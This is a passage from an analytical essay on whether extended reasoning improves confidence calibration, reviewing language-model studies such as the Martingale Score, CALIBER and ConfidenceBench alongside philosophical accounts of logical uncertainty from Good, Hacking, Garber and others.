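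If the overall gaps between confidence and accuracy are right, overconfidence halved between the smallest and largest budgets because accuracy rose much more than confidence. Adding each gap to the accuracy gives an average confidence of 0.954 with no reasoning and 0.984 at the largest budget. These figures are uncertain because only 42% of the responses in the whole study were usable. A model that hedges may not give a number, so the usable responses may be disproportionately confident.

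Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that a model commits to an answer in its first few tokens and that later tokens build on it. On their account, the reasoning then becomes more consistent and confidence rises, but the chance of being right stays the same. This fits one logic puzzle, on which the model gave the same wrong answer with confidence 1 both with no reasoning and with brief reasoning. But accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, which couldn't have happened if the model always kept its first answer, and they accept that real models can revise theirs.

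They also propose a rule for when to stop the model's reasoning. At intervals, a program would compare the model's stated confidence with the agreement among, say, five fresh continuations of its reasoning, and stop the model if its confidence exceeded the agreement by more than 0.1. For example, it would stop the model if it stated 0.95 and four of the five continuations agreed. They haven't tested the rule, and it would miss a mistake that all five continuations shared. It also returns the confidence that triggered the stop, so the user in this example would still receive 0.95.

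In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) draw a more negative conclusion about reasoning. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists label many findings with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. They removed the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, reached 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Its guesses were also too high on average, by 6% with no reasoning and by 21% at 384 tokens.

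The early gain is only ten statements out of 300 and could be chance, but the later fall is larger. The experiment measures how well the model estimates the scientists' confidence, not how accurate its confidence in its own answers is. A model could guess "high" while giving that label only a 40% probability, and the study would not record the 40%. The results show that extra reasoning can bias a judgment, but they don't contradict the finding that reasoning models are better calibrated about their own answers.

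### Reasoning with search

Lacombe and colleagues also let the models search online. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, a far larger gain than Gemini 2.5 Flash got from any amount of reasoning. They conclude that lack of access to evidence limits the models more than lack of reasoning ability does.

Search gives the model new evidence, so it changes the ideal posterior as well as the calculation. A model reasoning without search can only make better use of the question and what it learned in training. In this experiment, search may also have found the labels themselves, because the reports are public and print each label in brackets after the statement. If it did, the 89.3% is a poor measure of how well the model would judge evidence that didn't include the answer.

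### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models also answer more questions correctly when they reason for longer. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) measures ability in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 logits when its thinking budget rose from low to high. In the simplest version of the scale, this multiplies the odds by 2.5, which would raise a 50% chance of solving a question to 72%. But GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits when its budget rose above the high setting. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether the models' confidence was well calibrated.

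ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did measure stated confidence. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options, on which a model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, but the study varied the amount of reasoning only for an older model, GPT-5. Its score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

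GPT-5 did better at standard effort than at low effort, though part of the gain may come from answering more questions correctly. On 200 questions, the difference between standard and high effort is too small to show that further reasoning does harm. A quarter of the questions were ones that no amount of reasoning could settle, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. For these, reasoning can at most show a model that it has to guess.

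### The Martingale Score

A model's confidence can become more accurate and still change in a predictable way, which violates the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for such changes by comparing models' beliefs before and after steps of reasoning. They fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose beliefs of 0.8 rise to 0.83 on average and beliefs of 0.2 fall to 0.17. As the starting belief goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the average change goes from −0.03 to 0.03, so M is 0.06/0.6, or 0.1. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because the reasoning tends to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned.

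The researchers tested six models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their opinions, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. The researchers prompted each model in three ways: telling it to support its existing belief, telling it to consider that it might be wrong, and adding no instruction. The combinations of model, question source and prompt gave 54 settings with an ordinary chain of thought. In another 54, two copies of the model debated each other. GPT-4o was the judge.

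| Questions | Positive slopes with chain of thought | Average slope | Positive slopes with debate | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Contested opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Paper decisions | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, and 48 of these were statistically significant. The study reports the averages for forecasting and opinions with chain of thought, and the other averages are calculated from its published slopes. It also reports an average of 0.086 for paper decisions with chain of thought, but this matches the published slopes only if we ignore their signs.

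These slopes describe a single step of reasoning. If a slope of 0.037 applied at every step, forecasts that started at 0.2 and 0.8 would reach about 0.07 and 0.93 after ten steps.

Telling a model to consider that it might be wrong made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. All three negative slopes came from paper decisions in which the model was told to support its existing belief, the opposite of what one would expect. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, had significantly lower scores than the others. He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically.

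### The link to Brier scores

Forecasting questions eventually have known answers, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores. Settings with slopes further from zero tended to have worse scores. With chain of thought, the fitted line gives a score slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Always answering one half would score 0.25, so even the better settings did only slightly better than that.

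A single step of entrenchment would do little harm. Suppose a model's starting beliefs are calibrated, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and reasoning then moves each belief further from the average by a fraction c of its distance from it. This adds c² × 0.25² to the Brier score, which is less than 0.0001 when c is 0.037. Ten such steps compound to a c of 0.44 and add 0.012, enough to turn a score slightly better than 0.25 into one slightly worse.

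The association is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from comparing different models and instructions. An instruction to ignore opposing arguments, for example, could both worsen forecasts and increase the slope. The researchers adjusted for the model, the instruction and the type of reasoning, but the settings could differ in other ways. They also ignored the slope's sign, so a setting where beliefs moved back towards the middle counts the same as one where they moved away from it. They say the study does not demonstrate the link for paper decisions.

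### What the slope can and cannot show

A positive slope shows that someone who knew only the starting belief could predict part of the change. It doesn't show whether the starting belief or the reasoning was wrong. Suppose a model's starting beliefs are too close to 0.5, so that 80% of the statements it gives 0.77 are true, and 20% of those it gives 0.23 are true. If reasoning improves the model's calibration by correcting this on average, beliefs of 0.77 rise by an average of 0.03 and beliefs of 0.23 fall by the same amount. The slope is then 0.06/0.54, or about 0.11, which is slightly more than the average for contested opinions.

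We can use outcomes to distinguish timid starting beliefs from harmful entrenchment. He and colleagues found a small overall tendency for beliefs to move towards the truth, which fits timid starting beliefs. But steeper slopes were associated with worse forecasts, which suggests that something else was going wrong in many settings. With chain of thought, the slopes are largest for contested opinions, but these have no agreed answers, so we can't tell which explanation is right for them.

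Noise in measuring the starting beliefs pushes the slope down. If the judge happens to put a starting belief too high, its next estimate will probably be lower even if nothing has changed. Suppose true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judge's errors, which are independent, have a standard deviation of 0.05. A model with no real slope would then appear to have one of

−0.05² / (0.25² + 0.05²) = −0.038.

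This is enough to hide an effect as large as the forecasting average, so the true slopes could be steeper than the published ones.

The judge could also create a positive slope. It had the whole chain of thought when it filled in the belief at each step. Its instructions were to use only the steps up to that point, but the ending may still have influenced its earlier numbers. If so, beliefs that were about to rise would already look slightly high at the start. Suppose each starting number includes a fifth of the coming change, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1. A model whose beliefs moved unpredictably would then have a slope of about 0.025.

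The researchers compared GPT-4o's estimates with those of three other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, which shows that the estimates aren't peculiar to one judge. But the people did the task the same way the models did, so all the judges could share a bias from seeing the ending.

A slope of zero doesn't show that the martingale property holds either. If reasoning raised every belief by 0.1, anyone could predict the rise, but the slope would be zero because the change would be the same for every starting belief. The rise would show up only in the regression's constant.

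### CALIBER's two confidence reports

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to report their confidence twice, once after reading the question and again after reasoning and answering. During training, a model attempts each maths problem 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for the first report is 24/32, or 0.75, on every attempt. The target for the second report is 1 on the 24 successful attempts and 0 on the other eight. The model earns a reward of 1 minus the squared error for each report, plus 1 for a right answer and 1 for following the required format.

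Before reasoning, the model can't predict which of its attempts will fail, so 0.75 is the best report it could make. Afterwards, it may have signs that this attempt went wrong. In one problem, 196 people had flu after two rounds of infection, and the task was to find how many people each person infected per round. The model first reported a confidence of 0.80. It then set up the wrong equation, 1 + x + x² = 196, and found that no whole number solved it. It guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30. The correct answer is 13, because (1 + 13)² is 196.

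The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table shows the larger model's results on maths problems and uses the second report where there are two.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.144 | 0.609 |
| Right answers only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
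| Right answers and confidence before reasoning | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| Right answers and confidence after answering | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers made it more accurate but made its confidence less reliable. Training it to report confidence only before reasoning gave a low expected calibration error (ECE), but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER did about as well on these problems as training the model to report confidence only after answering. Its advantage was clearer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions unlike its training problems, where its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best method with a single report.

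Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. The larger model's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.087 on the maths problems and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA. The smaller model did slightly better on the maths problems (0.024 instead of 0.028) but worse on all three sets of unfamiliar questions.

The study reports average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these by accuracy gives the overall averages in the next table. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of factual questions.

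| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B confidence before | 7B confidence after | 30B accuracy | 30B confidence before | 30B confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| SimpleQA | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the smaller model's average confidence from slightly too low to clearly too high. But confidence rose by 0.17 on right answers and only 0.03 on wrong ones, so after reasoning it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

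The larger model's confidence fell on average on all four sets, by between 0.10 and 0.43. Anyone who had seen these results could predict that its first report would be too high. The Martingale Score could miss this drift because it is a slope, which depends on differences between starting beliefs, and the first reports were near 0.9 on every set. The training may be the cause. The researchers found that the reward for the first report varies little between attempts at the same problem, so the other rewards can outweigh it. They trained the first report alone for a while to reduce this problem, but for a shorter time in the larger model.

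A reliable first report of confidence would help decide how much reasoning to give a question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a particular response from confidence in a model's ability to answer the question, and uses the second to divide a fixed amount of computation among maths problems. Dividing it using perfect knowledge of the model's ability gave the best results for every total amount of computation, and using the model's own stated confidence generally did better than dividing it equally. CALIBER's larger model first reports confidence of about 0.9 both on a set of questions where it answers 82% correctly and on one where it answers 5% correctly, so its first report could not guide how to divide computation between those sets.

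## Whether thinking can be treated as conditioning on evidence

In the standard Bayesian model, a person changes a credence only by conditionalizing on new evidence. Hacking thought that a calculation can supply this evidence, while Good added a separate axiom for changes that come from thinking. If Hacking is right, the standard model may need only a small change. A reasoner who can predict that more thought will lower her confidence would then be making a mistake, just as she would if she could predict that tomorrow's news would lower it.

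### The result of a calculation as a fact

Savage's bettor could find a remote digit of pi by looking it up in a printed table or by working it out on paper. Either way, she starts with a credence of one tenth in each possible digit and ends up knowing that the digit is 3. Reading the table is a way of getting evidence, and it would be odd to need a different rule for the calculation when her credences and bets start and end the same in both cases. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), similarly thinks it no more irrational to be ignorant of the smallest prime above a million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

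Treating the result as evidence also lets the bettor allow for her own mistakes. Suppose she gets such digits right 90% of the time, and her wrong answers are equally likely to be any of the other nine digits. If her calculation gives 3, she should conditionalize on "my calculation gave 3", and her credence that the digit is 3 becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1/9) = 0.9.

If she repeats the calculation independently and gets 3 again, her credence rises to 0.999. An omniscient reasoner could learn nothing about pi this way because she already knows the digit. If she saw a page with 4 as the answer, she would learn only that somebody had made a mistake.

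Good's theorem on free evidence and Lewis's argument from bets at two times both extend to calculations, as long as the reasoner has credences about the possible results. In Gaussian processes, each step of an unfinished calculation gives exactly the credences an ideal reasoner would have after conditioning on a summary of the data. Treating thinking as conditioning still requires a way for a reasoner to be unsure of a mathematical truth without being incoherent.

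### The problem of old evidence

Garber developed his method to solve a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised. Scientists often support a new theory with facts they already knew. Copernicus used observations from many centuries, and Newton used Kepler's laws. But if a scientist already knows e, her credence in e is 1, and so is her credence in e given any hypothesis h that she hasn't ruled out. Bayes' theorem then gives

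Cr(h | e) = Cr(h) × Cr(e | h) / Cr(e) = Cr(h) × 1 / 1 = Cr(h).

So evidence she already has can't support a new theory.

The orbit of Mercury no longer makes physicists more confident in general relativity, but they still call it good evidence. Garber suggests they mean that it would have raised their confidence if they hadn't known about it. This doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, when he already knew about the orbit. On Garber's account, it rose because Einstein learned that his theory implied the anomaly in the orbit. The account also explains why old evidence sometimes has no effect. A scientist who designs a theory to fit an observation knows from the start that it fits, so she shouldn't become more confident when someone points this out.

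Good's axiom doesn't solve the problem. It requires Einstein's credence in e given h to be 1 once he sees that h implies e. But if his credences already reflect his knowledge of the anomaly, this conditional credence was 1 before the derivation, so the axiom doesn't require any change. In the earlier example, his credence in h rose from 0.31 to 0.69 only because the calculation used likelihoods that left out what he knew about Mercury.

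Garber instead adds the sentence "h implies e" to the language and treats it as an unanalysed whole, like "it is raining". The probability axioms then allow any credence in it. He adds one rule, which makes "implies" behave like implication:

Cr(h and e and "h implies e") = Cr(h and "h implies e").

Anyone who is certain of h and of "h implies e" must be certain of e. Garber proves that a person can obey this rule and the probability axioms while being unsure of almost every implication.

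In his numerical example, a scientist is certain of e and has these credences:

| | h implies e | h does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When she discovers that h implies e, she removes the second column. Her credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

But her credences could be arranged differently. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, the totals would be the same, but the discovery would lower her credence in h to 0.25. Neither the axioms nor the added rule forbids this. Garber accepts that someone would have to check the historical cases to see whether scientists had the right sort of credences. Still, his method improves on Good's axiom in one respect. Once the scientist has her credences, they determine how the discovery will change them, so she can't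 decide afterwards that it counts for nothing.

Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. He thought the interesting question was which connections count as support, and that degrees of belief were at best a by-product. This is a fair complaint about a theory of scientific evidence, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide how much to bet on a scientific theory.

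### Results that nobody listed

Garber compares his method to a pocket calculator, into which the user enters only the statements that matter for the problem at hand, rather than to a scientific robot with opinions about everything. The method works for Einstein if he had already wondered whether his theory implied the anomaly. But a mathematician working on a hard problem may discover a concept that is new to her, and she can't have a credence in a statement about it before she can formulate that statement.

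She can reply by using broad categories, such as "I will prove it today", "I will refute it today" and "neither". These are enough if she learns only which category came true. But if she also stumbles on a link to another conjecture, the categories don't determine her new credence in that conjecture. Pettigrew's reasoner, who had three credences before noticing that one sentence meant "A or B", had the same problem.

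Conditionalization also takes computation. Suppose a scientist considers 20 hypotheses and observations, along with a statement for each ordered pair saying that one implies the other. That makes 400 basic sentences, which can be true or false in about 10^120 combinations. To get her new credence by conditionalizing, she has to remove the combinations her evidence rules out and add up the probabilities of the rest. If she can't finish this calculation either, she may have to treat its result as evidence too.

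Defenders of conditionalization can answer that it is a standard for judging credences, and that a reasoner may reach the credences it requires by a shortcut. Gaussian processes support this answer, because they let a forecaster update on one weather reading with only a few multiplications. For most other problems nobody has such a shortcut, so a reasoner with limited computing power can't compute the required credences.

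A pocket calculator can also demand too much when the problem is small. Ellery Eells objected that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not", however complicated it is. Elga and Rayo give an example in which Moriarty charges Watson £5 for a bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

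S means that it is sunny, and W means that it is windy. The first part of the sentence is true only if it is sunny, the middle part only if it isn't both sunny and windy, and the last part only if it is windy, so the sentence is a contradiction. Garber's method requires Watson to give it credence 0 immediately. An ordinary person might need a minute to see the contradiction, even though only two basic sentences are involved.

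### Reasoning in a limited number of steps

Skipper and Bjerring think that people aren't omniscient because they have limited resources for reasoning, and that restricting the language doesn't capture this limit. Their model instead limits the number of inference steps. It represents a person's uncertainty by a set of possibilities, each with a probability. Some are ordinary possible worlds, and others are lists of sentences that may be incomplete or contradictory. The person's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the possibilities that contain it.

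With n steps, she can apply up to n rules of inference to each list. Suppose lists with a total probability of 0.7 contain "it is raining", but none contains "it is raining or snowing". In one step, she can add the second sentence to every list that contains the first, which raises her credence in the second from 0 to 0.7. Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in n steps, she can reach a credence in B at least as high as her original credence in A. If she can prove a tautology in n steps, she can become certain of it.

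The model avoids the problem that long chains of known steps caused for Hacking's axioms. If B is one step from A and C is one step from B, C may still be two steps from A, in which case someone who starts at A with a budget of one step can reach B but not C.

It also deals with conditional credences, which can break down when a person is incoherent. If her credence is 0.3 in "A and B" but only 0.2 in B, the usual ratio gives 1.5 for A given B, which isn't a credence. Skipper and Bjerring instead define her credence in A given B as the share of the B-possibilities that also contain A. Suppose a person has these three possibilities:

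| Sentences in the possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| B | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.3 |
| A, B, "A and B" | 0.2 |

The usual ratio gives 0.2/1, or 0.2, because she hasn't put A and B together in the second possibility. The new definition gives 0.5. It always returns a number from 0 to 1 when her credence in B is above 0, and it preserves Bayes' theorem.

However, a step of reasoning in this model differs from conditionalization because it adds sentences to the lists without changing the lists' probabilities. It can therefore raise a credence but never lower one. Suppose Savage's bettor has ten lists, each containing the definition of pi and a different digit. If she has enough steps to compute the digit, she can add "the digit is 3" to all ten. Her credence in 3 rises from 0.1 to 1, but her credence in each of the other nine digits stays at 0.1. To lower those, she would have to conditionalize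 by discarding the nine lists that now contradict themselves and raising the probability of the remaining list to 1, but the model has no step that does this.

Franz Berto and Mark Jago raised another worry, that the model describes which inferences a person can make but not which she should make. Skipper and Bjerring reply that formal theories of evidence don't tell people which evidence to gather either. Good's theorem does offer some guidance on both questions, since it compares the expected benefit of information with the resources needed to get it.

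### A separate credence for each task

Elga and Rayo represent a person's beliefs with a table of credence functions for different situations, and they treat thinking as conditionalization. To allow for uncertainty about logic, they include possible worlds in which words like "and" don't work in the usual way.

When Watson attends to "S" and "not W", he gains the information that "S and not W" is true exactly when both are true. He conditionalizes every function in his table on this. He works through the rest of Moriarty's sentence in the same way, and by the end all his functions give it credence 0, so he declines the bet. Choosing what to attend to is itself a decision with drawbacks and benefits. If Watson would otherwise buy the bet, and thinks it 70% likely that a minute's thought would show him the sentence is false, the minute is worth £3.50 to him.

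The theory can still require a lot, even though it doesn't require omniscience. In an example from Dogramaci, a card player attends to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart", and gives them credences of 4/52 and 13/52. If she gives 1/52 to "the card is the ace of hearts", the theory requires her to give exactly 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo accept that this is too strict for many purposes.

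One might also object that the information Watson gains is about words. Gottlob Frege believed that every concept determines a set until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a proof that his system was inconsistent. Frege's mistake was about sets rather than words, and no possible world has the sets he believed in. Elga and Rayo answer that a belief belongs to the whole table, so Frege could have believed something impossible even if no single function gave it a positive credence. This protects the theory, but it separates what a person believes from the numbers that guide her choices. The answer also fits "and" better than it fits a digit of pi, since Savage's bettor understands every word of "the digit is 3".

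### Measuring how incoherent a person is

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) criticize earlier answers to Savage and propose measuring incoherence instead of redefining it. They start from de Finetti's betting game, in which a person must buy or sell bets at the prices she names. Someone who knows the digit of pi can therefore make Savage's bettor lose with a single bet.

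One strategy that Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss is to let a person have credences in A and in B but not in compounds such as "A and B". This can't prevent the loss, because the bet involves only one simple statement. Another strategy uses Good's idea of a statistician's stooge, an assistant who keeps part of the information from the statistician. The bettor could think of the digit as a number the assistant will read out, ignoring that it comes from pi. The reasoner who treated 999,983 as an arbitrary number near a million did much the same. They connect this strategy with a failure of the principle of total evidence, by which people should use everything they know.

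Their own proposal uses rates of incoherence, a measure they developed in 1999. It compares a person's guaranteed loss with the size of the bets, for example by dividing the loss by the sum of the possible payouts. Someone with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A loses $5 on two bets of $100, a rate of 0.025. Savage's bettor loses $90 on one bet of $100, a rate of 0.9. If a partial calculation raised her credence in the true digit to 0.5 and lowered the others equally, her rate would fall to 0.5. A complete calculation would reduce it to 0.

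This gives thinking a goal even when a person can't conditionalize. But the bettor can't calculate her own rate without knowing the digit. An obvious mistake can also improve the rate. A credence of one fifth in every digit has a rate of 0.8, which is better than 0.9, even though the ten credences add up to 2. The rate also depends on the choice of divisor. If we divided by the most she could lose on the bet, every credence below 1 in the true digit would have a rate of 1, so a partial calculation would appear to achieve nothing.

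### Credences that never settle

Even a reasoner who conditionalizes perfectly on each theorem she learns may get no closer to the truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) report in *Embedded Agency* that if her prior is computable, her credences can oscillate wildly as she learns more theorems.

The simplest proof is in Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018). It applies to any prior that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem of arithmetic a credence of 0. For any statement x with a credence between 0 and 1, some theorem t has a credence of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, a program could separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by checking which have a credence above 1/2 given x, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

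Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is also a theorem (here "implies" means only that x isn't true while t is false). A reasoner who conditionalizes on it removes the cases in which x is true and t is false. These cases make up at least half of her credence in x and none of her credence in not-x, so the odds of x fall by at least half. If her credence starts at 0.5 and the odds halve exactly each time, it falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 after one, two and three such theorems. Theorems of the form "not-x implies t" raise her credence again in the same way, and six of them bring it to 8/9. Someone who chooses which proofs to show her can move her credence up and down forever without telling her anything false.

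These theorems are no reason to doubt x, because t is true whether or not x is. Suppose the reasoner gives both x and t a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent. Learning "x implies t" lowers her credence in x to 1/3, and then learning t brings it back to 0.5. But a mischievous teacher can already have moved on to another theorem by then. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* adds that the teacher doesn't have to choose t cleverly, because going through all the theorems is enough.

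Her credences have the martingale property throughout. Before she learns whether x implies t, she gives the implication a credence of 0.75. If she learns that it is true, her credence in x will fall to 1/3, and if she learns that it is false, her credence in x will rise to 1. Her expected credence in x is therefore 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which equals her present credence. But the implication is a theorem, so her credence in x can only fall.

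She is certain that her credences will eventually settle down. They keep swinging only along sequences of results to which she gives probability 0, and the full set of arithmetical theorems is such a sequence. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a prior without a single correct hypothesis.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the swings. The prior is based on an imagined random process that draws sentences one at a time and lists them, skipping any that contradict earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Every sentence has a fixed positive chance of being drawn. When someone proves t, the reasoner conditionalizes on t being the next sentence listed, which is a stronger condition than t being true.

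An undecided sentence might always be the next one drawn, so its credence can't fall below its chance of being drawn. For the same reason, its credence can't rise above 1 minus its negation's chance of being drawn. If both chances are 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99. Eisenstat also proves that the credences converge to limits that don't depend on the order of the announcements.

His result supports the view that thinking can be conditionalization, provided the reasoner's evidence includes how she came to learn a theorem. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out a practical limit. The chances of being drawn must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. Credences in all the others could swing across a wider range before settling.

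*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it over time without conditionalizing a fixed prior on theorems. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

### When a credence may drift

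A coherent person has the martingale property, meaning that her credence today equals the credence she expects to have tomorrow on average, if she is certain to conditionalize on exactly one of a list of possible results. Without this property, she can act against her own interests. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6 today and she is certain that it will be 0.7 tomorrow. Today she will accept $60 for a promise to pay $100 if it rains, and tomorrow she will buy the promise back for $70, losing $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe this danger as a conflict between what a person does on Monday and what she does on Tuesday.

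But a person may expect her reasoning to go wrong. If she knows she becomes overconfident when tired, she can expect a credence of 0.6 to reach 0.7 by midnight. She shouldn't move to 0.7 now, since she has no reason to trust the later credence. Instead, she should stop thinking about the question before midnight, or refuse to bet when she is tired.

She may also be unable to see the drift, like the reasoner who wrongly treated her last 143 divisions as independent. Before doing them, that reasoner expected a 67% chance of ending at 0.89 and a 33% chance of ending at 0, which averages to her credence of 0.60, as the martingale property requires. But only 60% of such numbers pass, so her later credence averages about 0.53. She satisfies the condition by her own estimates, but anyone who has counted the primes can predict that her credence will fall on average.

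This failure is excusable if finding the error would take more effort than it is worth. By Hacking's standard, an opponent who knows no more than she does couldn't be sure of profiting from it. Once someone shows her the count, however, correcting the error takes almost no effort, so limited thinking time no longer excuses it. The slopes researchers have measured in language models are averages over many cases, so they can reveal a bias that someone could correct with little effort, but they can't show that any single change of credence was unreasonable.

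A person who has no credences about the possible results of her thinking has no expected later credence to compare with her present one, so the martingale property doesn't apply to her until she has decided what she might discover and how likely each result is.

### The six cases compared

Conditionalization describes computation-aware Gaussian processes exactly, as long as the forecaster chooses her weights without looking at the readings. It also describes the corrected tally in the Bayesian sampler. A person would report that tally if she started with the right symmetric prior over her generator's propensity and conditionalized on her draws. Conditionalization doesn't describe a plain tally, which would make her certain after a single draw.

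Hacking's bettor conditionalizes if she accepts the dynamic assumption, and Good's reasoner is free to do so. Bounded conditioning rules out values of the ideal posterior but doesn't determine how to divide credence among the remaining values. The guarantee for optimal estimators comes from comparing them with rival programs. For language models, no rule connects the chain of thought to the reported confidence.

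In the table, improvement means getting closer to the target or having a better expected score. For Good and Hacking, the average is weighted by the reasoner's own credences, which may be wrong.

| Case | What stays fixed | What the credence aims at | Coherent at every stage? | When improvement is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's dynamic probability | The evidence, such as a chess position | The probability after seeing every implication | Only for implications already seen | On average, if thinking is free and the reasoner conditionalizes |
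| Hacking's personal probability | The question and the bets on offer | The truth | Only by his weaker axioms | On average, if the dynamic assumption holds |
| Unfinished calculation of a posterior | The prior, the model and the data | The ideal posterior | Yes for Gaussian processes with weights chosen in advance; not for midpoints of a range | At each step for the width of the range or the total variance; a single estimate can get worse |
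| Tally of independent samples | The generator | The proportion that unlimited draws would give | Yes for a plain tally if the same draws answer every question | On average |
| Best estimates within a computation limit | The distribution of questions and the class of rival programs | The lowest average squared error that an efficient program can reach | Approximately, on average over large questions | Only in the limit for optimal estimators; not at all for heuristic estimators |
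| Language models' confidence | The question and the trained model | The chance that the answer is right | No | Not at all |
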